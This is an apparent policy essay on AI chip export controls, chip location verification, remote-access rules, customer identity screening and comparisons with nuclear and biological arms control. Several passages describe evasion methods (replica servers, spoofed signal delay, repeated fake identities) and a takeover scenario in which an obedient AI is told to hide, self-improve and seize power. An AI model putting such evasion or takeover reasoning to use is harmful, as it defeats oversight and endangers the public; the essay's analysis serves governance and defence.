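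Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that compute largely determines how capable a model is. Leading AI companies spend most of their money on it, and in the analyses they cite, the correlation between a model's compute and its results on standard tests is over 95 per cent. The link is weaker for a model distilled from another company's, since some of its ability comes from compute that the other company paid for. Training costs also keep falling.

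AI chips become harder to control as they move further down the supply chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells some chips directly to users. Others pass through server builders such as Dell, a few large distributors, and small resellers scattered around the world.

How much chip controls achieve depends on what a malicious party wants the chips for. Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, so a terrorist group has almost no chance of doing it unnoticed, but retraining a small published model takes only a handful. A few chips may also be enough to run a model, though the number of chips limits how many copies can work at once.

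Chip controls could hold back a police state that wanted AI to read everybody's messages, even if it had stolen the weights, because it would need to run a huge number of copies. They might not stop a cult that wanted advice on growing a virus, since one copy might be enough.

### Following a chip after its sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs export controls. Its basic tool is the export licence. A seller tells BIS which chips it wants to ship and who will receive them, and BIS can refuse. But the buyer may not do what it promised. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a facility in Singapore that buys chips under a valid licence and then sends them illegally to China.

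Restricted chips seem to be reaching China on a large scale. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached the country. If each chip and its cooling draw about 1.5 kilowatts, that is roughly a million chips. The estimate comes from a single firm, but even a tenth as many chips would be a serious leak.

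Records of resale could help officials trace such chips. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies with a good record could skip some licences if they reported every resale or relocation. Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors follow a random sample of chips through contracts, shipping documents and warehouse logs, but they rate this method's effectiveness as low. Smugglers can forge documents and hide behind layers of companies. Nvidia and the server builders are liable for what a reseller does only if they know it intends to divert the chips. But the law requires companies to ask questions when they see suspicious signs, and they can't escape this duty by telling their sales staff to discourage customers from explaining their plans.

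Avellar and Grunewald rate physical inspections of chips as highly effective but expensive. BIS has a small budget and outdated technology, so it can't visit every data centre. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace machines that had already gone. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the credentials of everyone they meet and make sure the machines run.

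Video inspections cost less than visits, but AI can now generate a convincing live picture of a data centre that doesn't exist. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Neither visits nor video help with a site inspectors don't know about. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centres. That is plausible for a huge building with its own power supply, but less so for a few hundred chips in an ordinary warehouse.

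BIS could instead inspect a random sample of an owner's chips. Under this proposal, the owner would get a list of serial numbers and have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office, which would check and return them. This method would be much better at finding large diversions than small ones. If a company bought 1,000 chips and secretly sent 100 of them to China, a request for 30 chips would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If the company had diverted only ten, the chance would be about 26 per cent. A smuggler could also put a missing chip's number on another chip, so embassies would need staff who could spot a fake.

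### Locating a chip and switching it off

Measuring signal delay is a cheaper way to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip proves its identity with a secret key when it answers. Signals in ordinary optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer arrives 5 milliseconds after the server's message was sent, the chip can be at most 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server there. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how officials could combine the delays from several servers to estimate a chip's position. Hendrycks and colleagues put the accuracy at tens to hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country.

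Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little compared with the big chip companies' profits. Engineers have already built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chip, and Nvidia is developing its own.

A slow answer proves little, because the owner can send the signal by a roundabout route. Owners can also use a fast private cable to make a distant chip seem closer. This can work if officials base their estimates on typical internet speeds, which are much slower than the physical limit. Hackers might also take over one of the trusted servers. A chip can't answer while it is in a crate, so a smuggler could divert it before anyone installs it. Officials would notice that it had never answered only if they kept a register of every chip that should answer.

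Periodic authorisation would go further and stop smuggled chips from working. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that chips could need a new digital signature at regular intervals, which smuggled chips wouldn't get. This would remove much of the reason for smuggling. But whoever issued the signatures could also shut down an honest customer's data centre, deliberately or by mistake, and a hacker who stole the signing key could authorise smuggled chips. Foreign buyers might reasonably hesitate to build a hospital system on chips that another government can switch off.

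This objection has already shaped legislation. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Nvidia opposes "backdoors" and "kill switches" in its chips. A campaign page supporting the bill, *The Chip Security Act*, replies that the text rules out any reading that would require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026, and *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that it might become part of the Senate's annual defence bill. The bill would help officials locate a smuggled chip, but someone would still have to recover it.

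Avellar and Grunewald suggest that officials use signal delay for routine checks, ask for a video tour when something looks wrong, and save visits for the most suspicious cases. This wouldn't catch everyone, but it would make smuggling riskier and more expensive. Covering chips that companies have already sold would also take time, and some of those chips may never get the new software.

### The US rule on renting chips

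Until recently a company could avoid most of these controls by renting computing power. BIS concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains. But a Chinese company could still use chips owned by another company. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a *New York Times* report that the firm Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba.

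BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November 2026, closes much of this gap. It covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide these companies with a significant amount of computing power, directly or through an intermediary.

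According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by another law firm, the threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked and work as one.

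If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after the original sale, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if somebody else bought the chips. Data centres that already had such customers when the rule came out have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or face export restrictions. BIS decides each application on its merits, so the rule is not a complete ban. The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

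BIS added a separate licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or further limits on chips.

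The aim, as BIS (2026) said when it released the rule, is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Several ways around the new one remain:

- A company could rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected data centres. It would struggle to train one giant model this way, but it could run many copies of an existing one.
- The supplier must know about the prohibited use. BIS requires careful checks on ownership, but a well-hidden owner may still get past them.
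- Chinese developers could train on chips already in China and rent foreign ones only to run the finished models. SemiAnalysis expects some to do this, according to AIAIAI.FYI.
- BIS refers to "overseas" data centres in one passage and to data centres "wherever located" in another, so it is unclear how far the rule reaches inside the United States.

The rule also does nothing to stop a malicious group with no connection to the listed countries. It is meant to hold back a rival state's AI industry, and the companies it affects mostly want to sell chatbots and software. In the earlier calculation, it is closer to a blanket limit than to selective exclusion, so reliable goal-setting would somewhat weaken the case for it.

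At the same time, BIS formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of controls from January 2025 that it had never enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that this removed an export category for the weights of advanced models. The US government has therefore tightened its rules on renting chips while dropping a control designed for model weights. Restoring that control might be worthwhile if people could reliably set a stolen model's goals.

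### What the rule could do to Moonshot

The clearest early sign of an effect comes from Moonshot, the developer of Kimi K3. Its major releases usually come about six months apart, but people familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

Unnamed people made this worst-case forecast a week after the rule took effect. Moonshot might get a licence or stay below the threshold. But a delay would matter well beyond China, because anyone can download the company's models.

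The case of Z.AI, another Chinese developer, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of chip controls. Its next flagship model was already late, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the new rule could push the launch into 2027. But a chip shortage also gives developers a strong reason to use fewer chips, and Z.AI has meanwhile released a smaller model that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

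### Checking who rents computing power

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, to check their largest customers much as banks do. Providers would verify who was behind an order, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. The checks would apply only above a certain amount of compute, and officials would adjust the threshold as technology changed.

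Egan and Heim saw an important advantage in controlling cloud access rather than chip sales. A cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer is using and can cut it off at any time, while a seller can't easily get a chip back.

Later US rules have adopted parts of this idea. Under the *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS told companies to treat it as a warning sign if certain foreign customers wanted computing power to train an advanced model. A January 2026 BIS rule attaches similar conditions to some chip sales to China. The buyer must have strict know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and the seller must give BIS a list of remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other countries (Federal Register, 2026). The November rule extends ownership checks to data centres elsewhere.

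These checks mainly screen for forbidden countries and companies, not for bad intentions. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches corporate records for hidden links to restricted buyers. They also suggest comparing a customer's stated use for the chips with its normal business. A small furniture maker that wants 5,000 AI chips should have to explain why. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this comparison as low, presumably because a front company can call itself an AI start-up.

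Setting the threshold for customer checks is difficult because retraining a model takes much less compute than training one. A threshold of several hundred chips would catch someone building a large model from scratch but miss almost everyone removing the safeguards from a small downloaded one. To catch them, providers would have to investigate people who rent a single chip for a day, including many students.

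A threshold in between could help against people who steal the largest models. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a model with one terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them, and retraining it takes considerably more. If providers checked everyone who rented a few dozen advanced chips at once, a thief would have to pass the check, find a careless provider or buy the hardware. Many honest laboratories would be checked too, but they would usually have an address, a website and published work to show.

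The provider can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, but it may not be able to tell which model is running without reading the customer's data. Identity checks would therefore be most useful when the provider already had another reason for suspicion, such as a warning that a particular model had been stolen.

### Checking who asks a model for help

Reliable refusals would make checks on ordinary users less important, but the checks would still be useful because honest and malicious people may send a model the same request. The model can ask what they plan to do, but a malicious person will lie. Pharmacists have the same problem with dangerous drugs, so they ask for a prescription.

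Some AI companies have begun to limit access to some models with strong cybersecurity skills to approved users. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, to a limited group of organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The programme, called Project Glasswing, includes Apple, Google, Microsoft and others, which can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products. Anthropic chose the participants, so it could concentrate on organisations whose software many people depend on.

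OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which began in February 2026, is open to more people. Individuals can verify their identity, and companies can apply on behalf of their security teams. Approved users get fewer refusals when they do security work, but the programme still forbids them to steal data or spread malicious software. Wider access helps independent researchers who find flaws in small projects and would never get an invitation from a large company, but it also makes it easier for a criminal with convincing documents to join.

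A similar system could work for biology. Before the model helped to modify a virus, the user's laboratory could confirm that the project exists and has passed its safety review. Few people need this kind of help, so the developer could check each of them carefully.

Reliable goal-setting would make these programmes work better. The developer could tell the model which permissions each user has, and the model would follow them every time. A user without permission may still persuade today's models to help, which makes the check much less useful.

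Checking customers' identities would deter some people from misuse, because someone who has given a real name and employer is easier to find after an attack. It wouldn't deter someone who expected to die in the attack. A verified identity also doesn't prove good intentions, since a real virologist could plan an attack.

### Screening a million people

Even an accurate check produces many mistakes when very few applicants are malicious. Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply to use a powerful model and 100 of them want to do serious harm. The check catches 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others.

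| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 |
| Approved | 10 | 989,901 |

The check stops 90 of the 100 malicious people, but it also flags about 110 honest people for each malicious one. If the company treated every flagged person as a suspect, it would almost always be wrong.

Such a check could still be worthwhile. If each malicious applicant who got access had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the check would reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe from about 63 per cent to about 10 per cent. Nearly 10,000 people would lose access to a useful tool, but that harm is small compared with a catastrophe. The same check would be hard to defend if the worst likely outcome were a lot of spam.

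The company could review the flagged applications by hand before rejecting anyone. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90 per cent of the malicious people in this group and clear 99 per cent of the honest ones. They would reject 81 malicious people and only about 100 honest ones. But they would also clear nine malicious people, bringing the total who get in to 19. At an hour per application, the reviews would occupy about six full-time employees for a year.

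Checking fewer people would help even more. Most users never need help with viruses or computer break-ins. If the company screened only the 20,000 who asked for it, and all 100 malicious people were among them, the first check would again catch 90 but flag only 199 honest people. Nearly a third of those flagged would now be malicious, and the other 980,000 users could use the model without showing a passport.

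### Privacy, cost and evasion

Identity checks force honest people to hand over sensitive information. A company's list of everyone who works with dangerous pathogens would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services. A government could also demand the names of people who had asked a model about politically awkward subjects. These are good reasons not to require identification for general use. They are weaker reasons not to require it for the riskiest kinds of help, where the users are mostly professionals whose employers already know what they do. A separate organisation could also check the documents and tell the AI company only whether the person had passed. That organisation would have its own sensitive list to protect, but the AI company would find it harder to match names to questions.

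Chip controls raise a smaller privacy problem. A location check reveals roughly where a chip is, but not what its owner is computing. Inspections and checks on how a customer uses the chips reveal more. Companies will worry that an inspector could pass their secrets to a competitor.

The November rule is already costly. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, and that Nvidia has told its partners to stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. BIS may have wanted to stop some of that business, but some probably belonged to honest companies affected only because of their location. Checks on individual customers cost much less, though the expense would burden small cloud providers more than large ones. A shared verification service could reduce that expense, as could clear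 rules about which customers are exempt from checks.

Evasion is a harder problem. In the screening example, a malicious applicant has a 10 per cent chance of passing. But if that person can return with a new identity each time without the company connecting the attempts, seven tries give a better than even chance of passing at least once. An intelligence service can produce convincing identities in large numbers. Others can avoid the check by paying an approved user for access or taking a job with one. The contractors who used Mythos Preview without permission in 2026 already worked for firms that Anthropic had hired.

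Avellar and Grunewald reply that a control people can evade can still be useful if it makes evasion more expensive. This argument is convincing when applied to people who act on impulse or have little money, and to smugglers seeking a profit. It is much less convincing when applied to a state, which can pay, or to a patient group that needs to succeed only once.

Malicious people can also avoid one company's checks by using a competitor that offers the same dangerous help without them, or by downloading an equally capable model. A government that wanted customer checks to prevent catastrophes would therefore have to require them of every provider of the most dangerous abilities, and keep models with those abilities from being released for download. For abilities that anyone can already download, it would do better to skip the checks and spend the money on defences.

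## Would AI then resemble nuclear weapons?

If goal-setting became reliable, AI would resemble nuclear weapons more than it does now. The danger would depend mainly on who held it, and governments could use it to threaten and deter each other. But AI would remain much easier to copy and hide than a bomb, so the methods that have kept nuclear weapons to a few states would work less well on it.

### How governments limit the spread of the bomb

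The central agreement is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promise not to help anyone else get one. All other members promise not to build or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to nuclear energy, members with the technology agree to share it for peaceful purposes, and the armed states agree to negotiate towards disarmament. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

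The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections and measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the type of uranium that sustains a chain reaction.

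Inspectors try to visit often enough that nobody could divert a significant quantity of nuclear material between visits. The IAEA sets that quantity at 8 kilograms for plutonium, so if someone could secretly remove a kilogram a month from a plant, inspectors would have to visit at least every eight months. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms. If the IAEA adopted that figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money, so the choice of threshold is political as well as technical.

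The IAEA expects inspections to deter states through the risk of early detection. Inspectors used to concentrate on the material and sites that states declared. In the 1990s, after some states were found to have undeclared material or sites, the agency began checking whether declarations were complete, and in 1997 it adopted a model agreement to support this. Coverage is still uneven. The agency checks only selected facilities in the five recognised nuclear states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

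Supplier controls back up the inspections. Members may not sell nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material will be under inspection. Exporting countries coordinate the rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Governments have also paid to remove weapons. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus were left with the world's third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear arsenals. US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar founded a programme in 1991 to secure and dismantle such weapons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. All three countries gave up their arsenals, and in 25 years the programme deactivated more than 7,600 warheads.

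Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises, plus India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the total at about 12,187 warheads. The institute also thinks the system is weakening. The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, and in May the NPT's members failed, for the third review conference in a row, to agree on a final document. In one dispute, Iran objected that the text no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities, according to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

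Only nine states have nuclear weapons after eight decades. The nonproliferation system has been useful despite its flaws, though it is hard to say how much the treaty contributed, since some states never wanted a bomb and others relied on an ally's.

### What obedience adds to the comparison

A threat works only if whoever makes it can both carry it out and hold back. Suppose a government threatens to shut down a rival's power grid with an AI system that ignores one in ten orders to stand down. The rival gains less by giving in, because the attack may come anyway. Reliable goal-setting would solve this problem, making AI more useful for threats and deterrence.

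An AI system that nobody can direct is more like a pathogen leaking from a laboratory than a nuclear weapon, because it endangers everyone, including its owner, whatever the owner intended. The danger from an obedient system depends much more on its owner's character.

Reliable goal-setting seems similar to the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe how the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union, since each side was safer if the other's bombs were locked. They quote Jason Matheny, a former US deputy national security adviser, who wants to find an equivalent for AI that competitors would also use.

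Alignment methods fit this description only partly. Sharing them with a rival would reduce the chance that its AI escaped control, which would benefit everyone. But better goal-setting also makes an AI system more useful for almost any plan, including an attack, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. A government might therefore be more willing to share tests for dangerous faults than methods for making AI obey.

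### A plan modelled on the Cold War

In March 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published a plan that applies nuclear strategy to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The plan combines deterrence between major powers, nonproliferation to keep the technology from rogue actors, and efforts to keep one's own country competitive.

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three alternatives. Leaving AI unrestricted would help terrorists. A voluntary pause would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, and nobody could verify that a rival had stopped. A secret AI weapons project modeled on the Manhattan Project would be easy to see from space, and China would not wait for the United States to finish it.

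Hendrycks and colleagues think states will deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. A state that gets close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the AI or keeps control and gains the power to dominate them. The rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project first, and a state that expects this has less reason to start one. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return.

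Sabotage could escalate in steps. Rivals might begin by spying on a project, then secretly corrupt its training or make its chips fail more often. If that didn't work, they could openly hack the cooling system or a nearby power plant, bomb the data centre, or threaten targets unrelated to AI. A state could put its data centre underground for protection, but construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost would rise to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers and disloyal employees could still get in.

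Such a standoff could easily turn into a war, so the plan includes precautions. States would make the steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistook a limited attack for the start of a larger one. They would build big data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, perhaps using AI inspectors that examined the code and reported only whether the project broke the rules. Inspections would give rivals less reason to attack a data centre that was only running chatbots.

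The comparison with mutual assured destruction is a little misleading. Under nuclear deterrence, states mostly threaten to retaliate after an attack, but under this plan they would threaten to attack before a rival's AI project succeeds. A closer precedent is the use of force against nuclear programmes, which has a mixed record. The United States and Israel bombed Iranian facilities in 2025. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's programme, but it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Rivals would also have to recognise a dangerous AI project in time, which may be harder than spotting preparations for a nuclear test.

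Reliable goal-setting would remove one of the two reasons for sabotage, since rivals would no longer need to fear that the project would escape control. It would also remove a reason for the leading state to restrain itself. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments in a race might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control, but at least some would hesitate. If they could expect a superintelligence to obey them, they would have more reason to build one, and restraining them would depend more on the threat of sabotage.

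The plan relies on keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states. Threats would do little to deter a group like Aum Shinrikyo, whose leaders wanted the apocalypse. Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. They would license chips, track their locations and verify the disposal of old ones, and data centres could install the tamper-evident cameras that nuclear inspectors use. Developers would secure their model weights and research ideas, and rely on model refusals and customer checks to prevent misuse. Governments would test these safeguards and hold developers partly responsible for catastrophic misuse.

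Hendrycks and colleagues expect the United States and China to cooperate on nonproliferation even if they remain rivals. The United States wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material because neither country would gain if terrorists got it, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the same reasoning applies to AI chips. They accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, but it would give governments time to stockpile protective equipment and make power and water systems harder to attack.

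The case for putting resources into this part of the plan would be stronger if goal-setting became reliable. The competitiveness part is mostly about national strength, such as building chip factories outside Taiwan in case China invades.

### If the first attacker wins

A darker prediction comes from the forum scenario mentioned earlier, in which several people or governments each control an obedient AI that can improve itself. It assumes that AI improves gradually enough for several groups to reach this point. The first group could stop the others only through something like sabotage followed by constant surveillance. It might not dare to try, or it might fail or start a nuclear war. So more groups gain control of such an AI, until one tells its AI to hide, improve itself, build weapons in secret and take over.

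In the scenario, this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the others even though all would be better off if nobody did. The dilemma is especially dangerous here because the players may face it only once.

Critics objected that this argument seems to require an attack that is easy for a malicious attacker but impossible for anyone else. If the first attacker wins, the first group to build such an AI should be able to use the same advantage to stop everyone else from building one. If it can't, a later attacker presumably can't either, so that attacker's victory would last only until somebody built a rival system.

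The best reply is that a takeover could be possible without being easy or acceptable. It might require killing millions of people. A decent government would probably refuse or put off the decision, while a ruthless one with the same power might go ahead. Stopping other people's AI projects for a few decades might also take much less force than ruling the world forever. The objection therefore shows that early prevention could be feasible, but not that anyone suitable would attempt it.

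The number of holders still matters. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder had a 1 per cent chance per year of launching such an attack and decided independently of the others. The chance of at least one attack in ten years would be about 40 per cent with five holders and over 99 per cent with 50. Deterrence could lower the yearly chance, and fear of being struck first could raise it.

After the discussion, the scenario's author placed more hope in an agreement among the first people to control such systems. They would declare a worldwide halt to further development, share the benefits to win other governments' support, and use their AI to enforce the halt with as little force as possible. During the halt, they would work out how to build an AI that acts on good values instead of taking orders, before someone dangerous gained control. As in the NPT, a few holders would offer benefits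 in exchange for restraint. The plan also depends on those holders sharing power they could keep, and the nuclear-armed states' slow progress towards disarmament is a discouraging precedent.

### Where the comparison fails

The main differences don't all point the same way:

| | Nuclear weapons | Powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips |
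| Copying | Each bomb needs more material | Copying the weights costs almost nothing |
| Civilian use | Mostly separable from bomb-making | Often the same model |
| Detection | Large plants and shipments are hard to hide | Large training projects are hard to hide, but running a copy is not |
| Owners | Governments | Mostly companies |
| Deterrence | Works between states, as far as anyone can tell | Could work between states if their systems obey them |

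The commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the physical bottleneck is too weak for a nuclear-style regime. It describes that regime as an "export cartel", which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. Chips come closest for AI, since one Taiwanese company dominates production of the best ones and depends on machines from one Dutch company. But people already smuggle chips, Chinese companies may learn to make equally good ones, and more efficient methods reduce how many a developer needs.

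The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Uranium ore is fairly common, but the industrial process that makes it usable in a bomb is difficult. Chipmaking is a similar bottleneck for AI. Klyman and Piliero, who also think the differences outweigh the similarities, accept that both technologies need finite physical inputs. They say the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

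A chip threshold also goes out of date, which is a bigger difficulty. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be about as dangerous in 2040 as it is now. But if the number of chips needed for a dangerous AI ability halved every year, a limit of 10,000 chips would have to fall to about ten within a decade to offer the same protection. An AI version of the "significant quantity" would need constant revision, and each revision would bring more honest users under inspection.

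Copying is harder to deal with. Klyman and Piliero point out that moving reactors, fuel or centrifuges across a border is easy to notice. But a thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Copying also limits what an AI version of the Nunn–Lugar programme could do. When workers cut up a missile in Ukraine, inspectors knew there was one fewer, but if a group deleted its stolen copy of a model, nobody could know whether it had kept another. Such a programme could still help countries secure their chips and the computers that hold model weights.

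Civilian uses of AI also can't be separated from dangerous ones the way civilian uses of nuclear technology can. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and the United States has agreements to supply nearly 50 countries with nuclear fuel or technology on conditions of this kind. But an AI model that helps chemists design medicines may also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

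Reliable goal-setting could make the line between civilian and weapons use clearer, at least for models that stay on their developer's servers. If such a model dependably refused to help with weapons, a country could use it for medicine and industry without receiving its weights, much as it can buy reactor fuel without owning an enrichment plant. Governments could then offer access to the best models in exchange for restraint. The offer would be less attractive to countries that didn't trust the supplier to keep the service running or to leave their data alone.

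Training the largest models takes conspicuous data centres, but somebody can run a smaller downloaded model on a few local machines, which are harder to detect. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, conclude that nuclear-style inspections are insufficient now that capable open models exist. They also note that the IAEA has no mandate to monitor AI models, even ones that might help someone build a nuclear weapon.

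Private ownership makes treaties harder to apply to AI. Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023, while governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. A treaty binds governments, which would then have to control the companies. There are precedents for this. The Outer Space Treaty holds states responsible for their companies' activities in space, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to outlaw helping terrorists get weapons of mass destruction.

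Pan and Cheng also propose taxes. A developer would pay more if tests showed that its model could help someone make such weapons, and less if it added safeguards or contributed to defences. This might encourage companies to take moderate risks more seriously. A tax is less suited to catastrophic risks, because a rich company could pay it and publish the model anyway, and no tax could compensate for a pandemic.

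Deterrence also works differently. Even an old, crude nuclear bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI's military value instead rises gradually with performance, according to a commentary in AI Frontiers, though it allows that superintelligence might be an exception. Without a clear threshold, rivals may struggle to agree on what should trigger a response. Specific abilities can have clearer thresholds. For example, a model either gives an ordinary group enough help to make a pandemic weapon or it doesn't, even if testers can't locate the exact point.

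To deter attacks, a state also needs to know whom to punish. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to make cyberattacks harder to trace, which would weaken deterrence even if every system obeyed its owner perfectly. An attacker might think it could escape blame, or a government might retaliate against the wrong country.

AI Frontiers recommends governing AI through standards bodies like those for medicines and aviation. This approach is sensible for preventing accidents and regulating honest companies. Aviation regulators can assume that airlines want to avoid crashes, but no regulator can assume that a terrorist with a stolen AI model wants to avoid harm. If reliable goal-setting left deliberate misuse as the main danger, AI governance would need access controls as well as standards.

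### Are biological weapons a better comparison?

AI resembles biological weapons in some ways. A small team can work on a pathogen in an ordinary-looking laboratory, and the same knowledge is used in medicine. Pathogens also reproduce, so a small sample can become a large supply, much as one copy of a model can become thousands. Screening customers who order DNA is much like checking the customers of an AI company.

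The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, but no international agency inspects laboratories or enforces the ban. Klyman and Piliero still see useful ideas for AI in biosecurity. Governments could sort AI laboratories into tiers by danger, require risk assessments like those for experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and give one agency the power to authorise a laboratory and another the power to shut it down.

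They also recommend limiting what states do with technologies that they can't keep from each other. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. A Cold War agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres at sea and required advance notice of some of them. An AI agreement could require states to announce large training runs and report dangerous incidents. Such promises are easier to break than limits on equipment, but they can still be useful after the equipment spreads.

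Governments would have less reason to give up obedient AI than biological weapons. A contagious weapon may infect the attacker's own population, whereas an obedient AI system could attack selected targets and also run factories and design medicines. Few governments would renounce anything so useful. Reliable goal-setting would therefore make AI's appeal to states more like that of nuclear weapons, but AI would still spread more like a pathogen. A policy copied entirely from either nuclear or biological arms control would miss one of these problems.

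### What governments are trying to agree on

Britain has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which it hopes to agree during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four aims on 30 November 2026 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay "out of the hands of bad actors".

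The proposal puts control first, which makes sense while goal-setting remains unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute had just written to Burnham that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). But only part of the fourth aim concerns who gets access to AI, and the published outline contains nothing like the NPT's ban on transferring weapons or its conditions on suppliers. The institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

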